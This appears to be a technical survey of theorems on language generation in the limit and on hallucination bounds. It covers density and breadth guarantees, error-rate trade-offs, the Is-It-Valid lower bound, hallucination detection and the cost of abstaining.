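If K is the set of positive integers, the multiples of 3 have a lower and an upper density of 1/3. The numbers with an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999 and so on) have a lower density of 1/11 and an upper density of 10/11, because their share of the numbers up to n keeps rising and falling as n grows. They make up 9 per cent of the numbers up to 99, 91 per cent of those up to 999, and 9 per cent again of those up to 9,999.

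Kleinberg and Wei measure a learner's breadth using *A*, the set of all valid strings it outputs over the whole endless game. Kalavasis and colleagues had instead looked at what a generator could output at a single stage.

### The race for new strings

No learner can guarantee a density above one half, even if K is the only candidate. Suppose K is the set of positive integers and the adversary always shows the smallest number that neither player has named. It shows 1, the learner says 2, the adversary shows 3, and so on. Whatever the learner does, the adversary names at least half of the first *N* numbers before the learner does. The adversary must eventually show the learner's numbers too, but it can do this at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. These are only 19 of the first million steps, so they do not affect the density.

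This ceiling comes from the novelty requirement, under which the learner gets no credit for a string the adversary has already shown. It holds even though this learner knows K and never makes errors. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, note that the ceiling rises to *C*/(*C* + 1) if the learner outputs *C* strings for each example, so nine outputs per example would raise it to 90 per cent.

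### Reaching one half without knowing K

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can have density zero because it keeps moving to smaller languages. Kleinberg and Wei's first alternative guaranteed a lower density of 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this to 1/2, so a learner that doesn't know K can guarantee the same density as one that does.

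Their learner also moves to smaller sets, but it regularly goes back to larger ones. At each step, it works from the intersection of some of the candidates that fit the examples, taken in list order. As long as these candidates still fit, it adds more, which makes the intersection smaller and safer. When an example rules one out, the learner returns to the intersection of the candidates listed before it.

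Suppose K is the set of even numbers and the surviving candidates are, in order, all positive integers, the even numbers, the even numbers except 10, the even numbers except 20, and so on. When the adversary shows 10, the learner returns to the intersection of the first two candidates, which is K. In general, the first surviving candidate that lacks part of K must eventually drop out. By then, the candidates ahead of it include K and all contain K, so their intersection is K. The learner returns to K infinitely often, but it cannot detect when it has done so.

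These returns guarantee an upper density of one half, but not a lower density of one half. Between two returns, the adversary may use up a long stretch of K while the learner is working from a small subset. The learner therefore keeps a reserve of strings. At step *t*, it adds the next *t* unused strings from its current set, or from its previous set if the current one has just shrunk. It always outputs the smallest string in the reserve, and reserved strings stay there even if the learner's set later shrinks.

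The proof compares the strings the adversary takes with those the learner outputs. Whenever the adversary takes a reserved string that the learner has never output, the learner has just output one that comes earlier in the order, so the adversary takes no more of the reserve than the learner does. The proof matches each string the adversary takes from outside the reserve to a whole batch of reserved strings at about the same place in the order or earlier, and it uses no batch more than twice. Because the batches keep growing, the share of these outside strings shrinks to zero. The learner therefore gets at least half of K in the limit. A simpler version of the algorithm without these batches guaranteed only one third, because the proof had to match some outputs to two of the adversary's strings.

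For countable lists, then, the 2024 impossibility comes from demanding full coverage, not from a general conflict between avoiding errors and producing a large part of K. But requiring only a fraction of K may not help if the learner must cover that fraction at every stage. Consider a learner that must name a candidate at each step and eventually name only candidates inside K. On the list where Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm ended up producing only powers of two, Kleinberg and Wei's results imply that this learner can name K itself infinitely often, but the adversary can also force it to name candidates of density zero infinitely often.

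### When the adversary withholds part of K

Real training text never contains every valid string. In a second version of the game, the adversary shows only an infinite part of K. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every countable list of languages, some learner eventually stops making errors, and if the part shown has lower density α in K, the learner's outputs have lower density at least α/2 in K.

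In this version, the learner cannot always name a candidate that lies inside K. Suppose the nth candidate contains every positive integer except n, K leaves out an odd number, and the adversary shows only even numbers. The examples contain no information about which odd number is missing. The learner can still eventually produce a set inside K by intersecting more and more candidates, since the intersection of the first hundred leaves out all the numbers from 1 to 100.

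The guarantee of α/2 is the best possible. Suppose the list contains the set of multiples of 5 and the set of all positive integers, and the adversary shows only multiples of 5. K might be either set, so a learner that has to stop making errors must eventually output only multiples of 5. The adversary can show half of these before the learner outputs them, which leaves the learner with at most a tenth of the positive integers if K is the larger set.

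### Gaps in the coverage

A learner's output can have high density in K and still miss long stretches of it. Suppose the output includes every positive integer except those from 2<sup>*k*</sup> to 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *k*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only 209 of the first million numbers are missing and the lower density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If neighbouring strings concern related subjects, the learner never covers the subjects that fall in the gaps.

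In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure coverage in every long stretch of K. They prove that for some countable lists, the adversary can make any learner that eventually stops making errors leave arbitrarily long stretches almost uncovered.

Whether this can happen depends on which candidate languages contain which others. Suppose we remove every language that has a tell-tale from the list, then repeat this with the remaining languages, since some may have a tell-tale once others are gone. If a finite number of rounds empties the list, a learner can cover half of every long stretch in the limit. Two rounds are enough for the set of all positive integers and the sets that leave out one number. The regular languages never get this guarantee. Removing a single string from an infinite regular language leaves another regular language,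 so no infinite regular language has a tell-tale and the rounds never remove any of them.

In their later paper, Kleinberg and Wei calculate the best possible local coverage for each language on any countable list. It can take any value from zero to one half, and a single learner can achieve the best value for every language on the list. But if the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, like the numerical representations of text in language models, achieving the best coverage of one possible K may require worse coverage of another.

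### Errors at a vanishing rate

All these learners must eventually stop making errors. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, relax this requirement and describe the problem in terms of precision and recall. Recall is the density of the learner's outputs in K. Precision is the limiting share of its distinct outputs that are valid. A learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 19 in the first million steps, and its precision is 1.

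Their learner spends most steps running Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm. At rare exploration steps, it instead outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. It therefore eventually outputs every valid string that the adversary never shows. If the part shown has lower density α and upper density β, the learner's precision is 1 and its recall is at least

$$\max\left(1-\beta,\ \frac{\alpha}{3}\right).$$

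The second term is α/3 instead of α/2 because the main algorithm misses a turn at each exploration step, so the adversary can show two new strings between the algorithm's outputs.

If the part shown has equal lower and upper density, this guarantee is better than Kleinberg and Wei's whenever that density is below two thirds. If the adversary shows all of K, the guarantee falls to one third, so Kleinberg and Wei's learner is better. In that case, no learner restricted to new strings can guarantee more than one half, because being allowed to make errors does not help it output strings before the adversary shows them.

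### Allowing some repeats

Strauss and colleagues also relax novelty, requiring only that a fixed share γ of the learner's distinct outputs were new when it first produced them. For any γ below 1, a learner can achieve both precision 1 and recall 1. It outputs the adversary's strings at exploration steps instead of skipping them, and these steps are rare enough to keep repeats within the allowed share. The table shows the recall a learner can guarantee under each combination of rules, always with precision 1.

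| Rules for the learner | 10% of K shown | 50% of K shown | All of K shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New strings only; errors eventually stop | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| New strings only; errors at a vanishing rate | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Some repeats; errors eventually stop | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Some repeats; errors at a vanishing rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the adversary shows all of K, even a tiny allowance for repeating examples doubles the guaranteed recall. This confirms that the ceiling of one half came from requiring novel outputs. But the learner gets the extra recall by copying its examples, which doesn't help it generalise.

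The high coverage figures for learners that keep making errors also depend on the game never ending. A learner that explored only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on would reach the hundredth string on its list at step 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If it explored at the square numbers instead, it would reach that string by about step 10,000 and make at most about 1,000 extra errors in the first million steps. But it would still be going through every possible string, so the method is not a practical way to improve a model's coverage.

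### Collections too large to list

For countable collections, a learner can always eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies uncountable collections, where this may be impossible. An example is the set of possible versions of an endless register of arbitrary birthdays. The paper measures the limiting share of time steps at which the learner errs. This share is a frequency over the whole game, unlike the hallucination rate, which is a probability for a single trained model.

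In one of their collections, the errors never stop but become ever rarer. The strings lie on an infinite binary tree, where each node on level n holds n strings of its own, counting the top as level 1. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path down from the top.

Once the adversary shows one string from a node, the other strings at that node must also be valid, so the learner can output one of them. It errs only when the adversary has just shown the last string at a node. The adversary needs at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 examples to finish 100 nodes, so the learner errs in at most 2 per cent of the first 5,050 steps and at most 0.2 per cent of the first 500,500. But no learner can stop erring altogether, because the adversary can finish each node in turn and then take a branch that does not contain the learner's latest guess.

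If every node instead holds four strings and has five branches, the lowest achievable error rate is one in four. The learner can output a valid string after each of the first three examples from a node, but the adversary can make it err after the fourth. Panigrahi and colleagues use more elaborate trees to show that every rate above zero, up to and including 100 per cent, is the lowest achievable for some collection.

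In the extreme case, the collection contains every infinite set of positive integers, and the adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a correct number. At each step, the adversary shows a number larger than any that either player has named. If it shows 1 and the learner says 10, it shows 11. If the learner then says 12, it shows 13. K is the set of numbers the adversary shows, and it never contains a number that the learner has named. The collection is so large that some language in it always fits the examples and excludes all the learner's guesses.

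Some uncountable collections do not force errors, though. Panigrahi and colleagues consider all sets of positive integers that contain the powers of two. The learner can avoid errors by outputting only powers of two, but these have density zero in the positive integers. If it outputs any other number, the adversary can leave that number out of K and still show enough of the rest for the learner's valid outputs to have density zero in K. The learner cannot guarantee a positive density at any error rate. More generally, for any density from zero to one half and any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which these are the highest density and the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee.

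An error rate per step can also hide how many different errors a learner makes. A learner that repeats one valid string for 99 steps and then outputs a new invalid one has an error rate of 1 per cent, but at least half of its distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that are not allowed to repeat their outputs, and they prove that every error rate above zero is again the minimum for some collection.

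## Errors in generating bounded by errors in judging validity (2025)

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues returned from the endless games of generation in the limit to the hallucination rate of a single trained model. They proved that this rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would be wrong if used to judge whether strings are valid. Their bound applies to errors of any kind and includes Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem on arbitrary facts as a special case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*.

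In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Haupt (2025) summarizes the idea that a generative model also solves a classification problem, so limits on classification also limit generation. This connection is useful because researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The framework divides a finite set of plausible strings into the valid strings, again called *K*, and the erroneous strings, called *E*. The source *p* produces only valid strings, and the model $\hat p$ is a probability distribution over all the plausible ones. The model's hallucination rate is $\hat p(E)$.

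The Is-It-Valid problem is to decide whether a given string is valid. The string is equally likely to come from the source or to be picked uniformly at random from *E*, the set of erroneous strings.

Any language model can be used as a classifier in this test by labeling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and erroneous otherwise. This threshold is natural because the test produces a string *x* from its valid half with probability *p*(*x*)/2 and each erroneous string with probability 1/(2|*E*|). If the model's probabilities matched the source, the rule would pick the likelier half. The base model is not trained on this test and learns from valid text alone.

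Let *m* be the model's misclassification rate on the test, and let *A* be the set of strings to which it gives a probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|K|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|.$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, not failure probability as in the earlier bounds. It compares how often the model and the source produce strings to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold.

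For the register of 1,000 people with arbitrary birthdays, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. This example assumes that the source mentions everyone equally often. One model has learned 700 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements its correct probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 30 per cent of its probability evenly over all possible dates for the other 300 people, which gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold, so the model rejects all 300 of the true statements it has not learned. It misjudges 30 per cent of the valid half of the test and none of the erroneous half, so *m* is 15 per cent. The table compares this model with three others.

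| Model | *m* | δ | Lower bound | Actual hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 700 birthdays, guesses the rest | 15% | 0 | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Only repeats the 700 it knows | 15% | 30 points | none | 0 |
| Gives every statement the same probability | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Matches the source exactly | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The bound is almost exact for the two models that hallucinate. The other two never hallucinate, which is consistent with the bound because one is miscalibrated and the other has learned every fact.

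### Two kinds of misclassification

The proof deals with each kind of mistake on the test separately.

Any erroneous string that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model, more than twice its probability of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test. These accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to *m*.

The model may also reject a valid string. Let *B* be the set of strings it rejects. The source produces only valid strings, so these mistakes contribute *p*(*B*)/2 to *m*. Because every string lies in either *A* or *B*, the probability that the model gives to *B* differs from *p*(*B*) by exactly δ, and so is at least *p*(*B*) − δ. The valid strings in *B* can use up only a little of this. There are at most |*K*| of them, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least

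$$p(B)-\delta-\frac{|K|}{|E|},$$

goes to erroneous strings. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Calibration matters only for the second kind of mistake. A model that rates many true statements too low has probability left over. If it is calibrated, it must assign that probability to other strings that it rates low, nearly all of which are false.

The inequality holds for every model and every error-free source. Unlike the 2023 theorem, it involves no random choice of world, and it assumes nothing about how the model was trained. Because it is so general, it doesn't by itself imply that any model must hallucinate. That conclusion needs a separate argument that *m* is large, and Kalai and colleagues give several, one for each cause of error.

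### Calibration at one threshold

A small δ is a weak requirement because δ compares the model with the source on only one set, *A*, whereas Kalai and Vempala's measure of miscalibration compares them across every group of statements. When the statements in each group have exactly equal probability, *A* is a union of groups, so δ cannot exceed the older measure.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make δ small, for the reason given earlier: rescaling a miscalibrated model's probabilities would lower its training loss. This loss is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over texts from the source. Suppose we multiply the probability of every string in *A* by a factor *s*, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. Texts in *A* gain log *s*, and all texts lose the logarithm of the new total. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss is

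$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A),$$

and its size is exactly δ. At a local minimum the slope is zero, so δ is too. The 2026 version also cites a 2023 paper by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran on when minimising a loss produces calibration.

The calculation is correct, but it uses the average loss over the whole source, while training lowers the loss on a finite sample. For example, the model that only repeats 700 birthdays fits its training data as well as any model can, but its loss on the source is infinite. Its training texts and outputs all lie in *A*, so the slope on the training set is zero. However, δ is 30 points because 30 per cent of new texts from the source lie outside *A*.

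The argument therefore requires that training also lower the loss on new text. This is a modest requirement for a single adjustment like this one. With 10,000 texts held back from training, *p*(*A*) can be estimated with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. If a model reads each text only once, its loss on the next text is an unbiased estimate of its loss on the source. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing samples from the source with the model's output. The samples would have to be new to the model, because otherwise the model that repeats its training data would pass.

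Kalai and colleagues also require the model to be flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. A model that writes token by token would have to adjust its first token according to how likely the finished string is to be in *A*. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models can anticipate their answers when the answers are short, but not when they must first reason through a problem. The case for a small δ is therefore strongest for short factual statements, where the bound is also easiest to apply.

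Nobody knows |*E*| for real text, so the threshold is also unknown. This is an obstacle for the auditor, but it doesn't weaken the argument from the loss, which works equally well at any fixed threshold.

### Questions and answers

The second version of the theorem adds prompts. A prompt *c*, such as a question, comes from some distribution of prompts, and the model gives a probability to each possible response. Each prompt has its own set of valid responses *K*<sub>*c*</sub> and its own set of erroneous ones *E*<sub>*c*</sub>. In the erroneous half of the test, the response is now a random wrong answer to a random prompt. The threshold is one over the smallest |*E*<sub>*c*</sub>|, and the bound becomes

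$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2m-\frac{\max_c|K_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta.$$

The middle term uses the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt, which may come from two very different prompts. If even one prompt is a true-or-false question, the smallest |*E*<sub>*c*</sub>| is 1 and the bound becomes uninformative for all the others. Applying the theorem to each type of question separately can avoid this.

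This version assumes that the training data consist of valid dialogues whose prompts have the same distribution as those the model will later face. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it does not hold.

### The singleton rate

Arbitrary facts are the first case in which Kalai and colleagues show that *m* is large. Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions. The source gives the correct answer to question *c* with probability α<sub>*c*</sub> and otherwise says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Each answer has only one wording.

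The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*. A question that appears five times, with one answer and four admissions of ignorance, counts as a singleton. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99 per cent,

$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

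The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, which here is the probability that the source will next answer a question it never answered in the training data. As in the 2023 proof, one can draw the answers to such questions after training has fixed the model. Suppose the model, as a judge, accepts a third of the possible answers to one of these questions. It then rejects the correct answer with probability two-thirds and accepts a random wrong one with probability one-third, on average. Its misclassification rate on this question is the average of the two, or one half. Any other fraction gives the same result. So 2*m* is, on average, at least the missing mass.

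Because the answers are independent, their total effect stays close to its average, so the proof does not need Markov's inequality, which made the 2023 bound weak for birthdays. The penalty for sparsity falls from 82 percentage points to 2/364, or about half a point. In the earlier example of a million people and a million training statements, the 2023 bound guaranteed nothing at 99 per cent confidence, but under the new one a calibrated model must hallucinate at least 24 per cent of the time.

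### How many examples the bound needs

Suppose 20 per cent of the training examples about birthdays are singletons and the model is calibrated, so δ is zero. The next table shows how the two penalties shrink as the number of examples grows. Its last column comes from the second half of the theorem, where Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is, again with 99 per cent probability, at most the figure shown. This model memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and a random date the rest of the time.

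| Birthday examples | Penalty from 2/364 | Penalty from sample size | Every calibrated model errs at least | The constructed model errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | no bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The lower bound rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. At a million, the sample-size penalty removes more than half of the singleton rate, but at a hundred million it removes very little. Above about 830 million, the sample-size penalty is smaller than the 2/364 penalty, and the bound slowly approaches 19.5 per cent.

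Most of the sample-size penalty comes from rounding in the proof, which keeps the formula short. Without the rounding, the same steps give a penalty of 2.7 percentage points at a million examples and 0.3 at a hundred million, so the lower bounds become 16.7 and 19.2 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The table shows that this is a good approximation for very large training sets. But this hallucination rate is measured over questions asked as often as they occur in the source, where famous people come up repeatedly, not over all people equally. The rate would be much higher among people whom the source rarely mentions.

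### Models that cannot represent the answer

A model can also fail the Is-It-Valid test even when the training data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues borrow a measure from agnostic learning, the study of learning when no available model may be right. They consider every classifier that can be made from a given family of language models by choosing parameters and a threshold, and call the lowest misclassification rate among them opt. Every model in the family has an *m* at least as high as opt, so one can replace *m* with opt in the bound.

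For multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain, they prove a version that does not require calibration. With *C* choices per question,

$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}.$$

The proof uses a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the model accepts each answer with the probability it gives that answer. If the model's error rate is *e*, it rejects the correct answer with probability *e* and accepts a random wrong answer with probability *e*/(*C* − 1). Its average misclassification rate is half the sum of these two probabilities. Some threshold does at least as well as the average, and rearranging gives the bound. Calibration no longer matters because there is only one correct answer, so any probability the model does not give to it goes to wrong answers.

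The paper's example uses a trigram model and two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. The best classifier is right half of the time, and with two choices the lower bound on the model's error rate is one half. For example, if the model gives "her mind" a probability of 0.8, it errs 20 per cent of the time on the first prompt and 80 per cent on the second, an average of 50 per cent.

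More text would not help this model, but a longer memory would. Kalai and colleagues see the same kind of failure in counting letters. In 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. Language models process this word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, overcame this problem by spelling out the word, and it reliably found one D.

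Nobody has calculated opt for a modern neural network, and for a large enough one it could be close to zero. The errors would then come from training that did not find the right parameters. The original bound still applies in that case because it uses the actual model's *m*, but it gives no estimate of how large *m* will be.

### Answers that are too hard to compute

Computational difficulty is another cause of errors. In one example, each prompt asks for the decryption of a coded message, and the source always gives the right answer. Enough examples might in principle determine the secret key. But the Is-It-Valid test requires telling a message paired with its own code from one paired with a random code, and no efficient program can do that if the encryption system is secure.

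Suppose there are a million possible messages, and the model judges correctly less than 51 per cent of the time on the test. Then *m* is above 0.49, and the model must give wrong decryptions at a rate of about 98 per cent minus δ. The result applies even though "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, because a calibrated model cannot give that answer much more often than the source does.

Kalai and colleagues mention two further causes of error without proving bounds for them. Models may err on prompts unlike any in their training data, such as one asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. They may also repeat falsehoods from their training text, a case the theorem excludes by assumption.

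### Why the claim covers only base models

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed calculations and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It makes no errors, but its outputs are distributed very differently from ordinary text, so its δ is large.

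In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala raised the obvious objection to a short version of the theorem that omits δ, which is that a model could always say "I don't know". If the source says this in 5 per cent of its texts, δ is 95 percentage points and the theorem no longer implies any errors. Vempala added that training after pretraining could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The 2026 version reaches the same conclusion and predicts that models that do not hallucinate will be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means matching the source's frequencies, so a poorly calibrated model that abstains when it is unsure can still judge accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

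The counterexample justifies the "only" in the heading, but "inevitable" needs more qualification. A base model that matched the source exactly would never err, and one that had learned every relevant fact would have an *m* of zero. The theorems support the claim that a calibrated base model will err wherever its training leaves it unable to tell valid strings from erroneous ones. Kalai and colleagues explain separately why such errors often survive later training, largely by pointing to tests that reward guessing.

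### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues discuss several objections to their framework. One is that it considers only plausible strings, although most possible strings are gibberish. They reply that the theorem still holds if nonsense is a third category that counts as an error when the model produces it but is left out of the Is-It-Valid test.

The theorem holds whichever errors one calls plausible, but that choice affects how much it guarantees. Suppose we add ten million misspelled birthday statements to *E*, and the model that knows 700 birthdays gives them all probability zero. Its hallucination rate is still 29.9 per cent. But the threshold is now so low that the model accepts every correctly spelled statement it was unsure about, and nearly all the erroneous strings on the test are misspellings, which it rejects. Its misclassification rate falls from 15 per cent to about half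 a per cent, and the lower bound falls from 29.7 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the misspellings go in the third category instead, the bound returns to 29.7 per cent.

Invented references to books and articles are a possible counterexample to the singleton-rate theorem, because few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues reply that this does not contradict a lower bound and suggest, much as Kalai and Vempala did in 2023, that poor models could be the cause. The reply is logically sound, but it means that a low singleton rate does not predict a low hallucination rate. Measuring *m* would make the reply more convincing. The explanation fits if a base model gives real references hardly more probability than invented ones.

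The framework also counts a long answer as one error however much of it is false, so a biography with one false date counts the same as one that is false throughout. Kalai and colleagues accept that measuring degrees of hallucination would be natural instead. They also concede that some errors depend on information outside the prompt. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong for that user, but nothing in the prompt or the response makes it an error.

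## What negative examples, abstention and post-training change

The breadth theorem applies to a learner that sees only valid strings, and the calibration bounds apply to a model whose outputs match the frequencies in its source. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can remove both conditions by giving the model feedback on its errors and teaching it to say "I don't know".

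### Breadth with labelled errors

Gold showed that every countable collection of languages is identifiable from examples labelled as valid or invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner with such examples can generate with consistency and breadth, at an exponential rate. They assume that every string, valid or not, has a nonzero probability of appearing and that the labels are always correct.

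If K is known to contain either every positive integer or all but one, a learner can allow every positive integer until one arrives labelled "invalid", then exclude that number. This learner is right from the start if K contains every positive integer, and if K leaves out 7, it is right as soon as 7 appears.

Labels also let the learner estimate the right batch size for its majority vote instead of guessing, which makes it slightly faster than a learner that identifies K from valid examples alone. The constants in the rate still depend on the source, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular sample size.

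Kalavasis and colleagues take their theorem as evidence that human feedback can reduce hallucinations without a loss of breadth. But human raters judge only a sample of a model's outputs, not every possible string. In the integer example, that kind of feedback would eventually be enough, because a learner that generates every positive integer will at some point output 7 and be corrected. However, no fixed number of judgments is enough. Even if a learner could choose a million numbers to be judged and all of them were valid, any of the remaining numbers might still be missing from K.

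*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for generation without breadth. Asking finitely many questions of the form "is this string in K?" does not let a learner generate from any more collections, but asking infinitely many does. The additional collections are all uncountable, since a learner can already generate from every countable collection without asking questions.

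### Detecting hallucinations

A developer could build a separate detector to check the model instead of training a better generator. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues study this as another version of Gold's game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). The adversary chooses K and a set *G* of everything the model can output. The detector sees the strings of K one at a time and can ask whether a given string is in *G*. After each example, it must say whether *G* contains any invalid string. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct after some finite number of examples.

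Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for every K in a countable collection, and every *G*, exactly when the collection is identifiable. Identifiability is sufficient because the detector can take the current guess of a learner that identifies K and check the first *t* possible strings for any that the model can output but the guess does not contain.

The other half uses a detector to identify K. The learner treats each candidate language as a model's output and runs the detector on it. It then guesses the first candidate that contains all the examples and that the detector classifies as free of hallucinations. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain all of K and more, which examples alone can never do.

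Suppose a model can output every positive integer, and K contains all of them or all except one. The adversary withholds 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must, because K might leave out 1. The adversary then shows 1 and withholds another number. If this continues forever, K is the full set and the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues themselves illustrate the impossibility with the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on. That collection is in fact identifiable, since the number *i* is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*.)

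Generating valid strings is easier than detecting invalid ones because a generator can restrict its output to a safe subset of K, whereas a detector has to assess whatever the model can output.

With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate languages. The detector reports no hallucinations until it sees a string labelled "invalid" that the model can output, and from then on it reports that the model hallucinates. The proof never uses the list of candidate languages, so the method works even for the endless register of arbitrary birthdays, which no countable list can cover. But success in the limit guarantees little, because a model that hallucinates still passes until someone shows the detector one of its errors.

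Karbasi and colleagues argue that their theorems explain why practical detectors benefit from labelled errors. They cite a detector by Azaria and Mitchell, trained on labelled true and false statements, that clearly outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities. This fits the theorems but is weak support for them, because a detector can do well on a test without finding every invalid string a model can output. Practical detectors can also use information that the game leaves out. SelfCheckGPT, for example, needs no labels and instead compares a model's answers to the same question, because invented answers tend to vary more than true ones. This relies on the model's probabilities, whereas the detector in the game has information only about which strings are possible. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it still works when some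 labels are wrong.

### Why labelled errors do not supply missing facts

In the Is-It-Valid problem of Kalai and colleagues, half of the training examples are errors labelled as errors, yet arbitrary facts remain unlearnable. This is consistent with the theorems above, in which labelled errors remove every obstacle, because those theorems allow unlimited data, while the Is-It-Valid bound applies to a model trained on a finite sample.

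Suppose a learner knows the birthdays of 700 of the 1,000 people in the register and receives 10,000 random false statements, all labelled as false. These rule out about ten dates per person, so a guess about one of the other 300 people is right about once in 355 attempts instead of once in 365. The learner would need nearly five million random false statements to see all 364,000 of them and work out every birthday by elimination. About 7,500 random true statements would be enough to learn every birthday, because each one rules out 364 false statements.

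Labelled errors are therefore very useful for correcting guesses that are too large, which is the difficulty in Gold's game, but they are a poor substitute for facts missing from the training text.

They can, however, teach a model which questions it cannot answer. If the learner guesses the birthdays of 100 people it has never read about, raters will probably mark all or nearly all of the guesses wrong. The marks contain almost no information about the birthdays, but they show that guesses about such people fail, and the learner can apply this rule to the other 200. To do so, it must be able to recognise the people it knows nothing about. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Kadavath and others which found that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is correct.

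### The price of abstaining

If the learner applies this rule and outputs "I don't know" instead of guessing, it stops hallucinating. But if the source never produces "I don't know", the learner becomes as miscalibrated as the model that only repeats the 700 birthdays it has learned. It also loses breadth, because it can no longer produce the 300 true statements it has not learned.

These are two measures of the same loss. For arbitrary facts, the loss matters little to users because each answer the model withholds had only a one in 365 chance of being right. It matters much more when the model withholds answers that would often have been right.

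Imamura shows that, to avoid hallucinating, a system may also have to abstain on questions whose answers follow from known rules. The system replies to each question with "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves some sentences, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that replies to every sentence can say "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones, even if its replies to the undecided ones do not matter.

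The proof uses a classical result about computable inseparability. Logicians have shown that if a set contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, no program can determine whether any given sentence belongs to it. If the program existed, the sentences to which it answered "yes" would form such a set, and the program could determine which sentences belonged to it.

The difficulty is choosing when to abstain. A program that searches all possible proofs will eventually settle every sentence that is provable or refutable, but it will run forever on one that is neither. If it abstains after a billion steps, it will always stop and never err, but it will fail to settle every sentence whose shortest proof or refutation takes longer to find.

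Imamura does not claim a new theorem of computability, and the result does not apply to every part of mathematics. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, a program can determine whether any given sentence is true.

### Grading that rewards guesses

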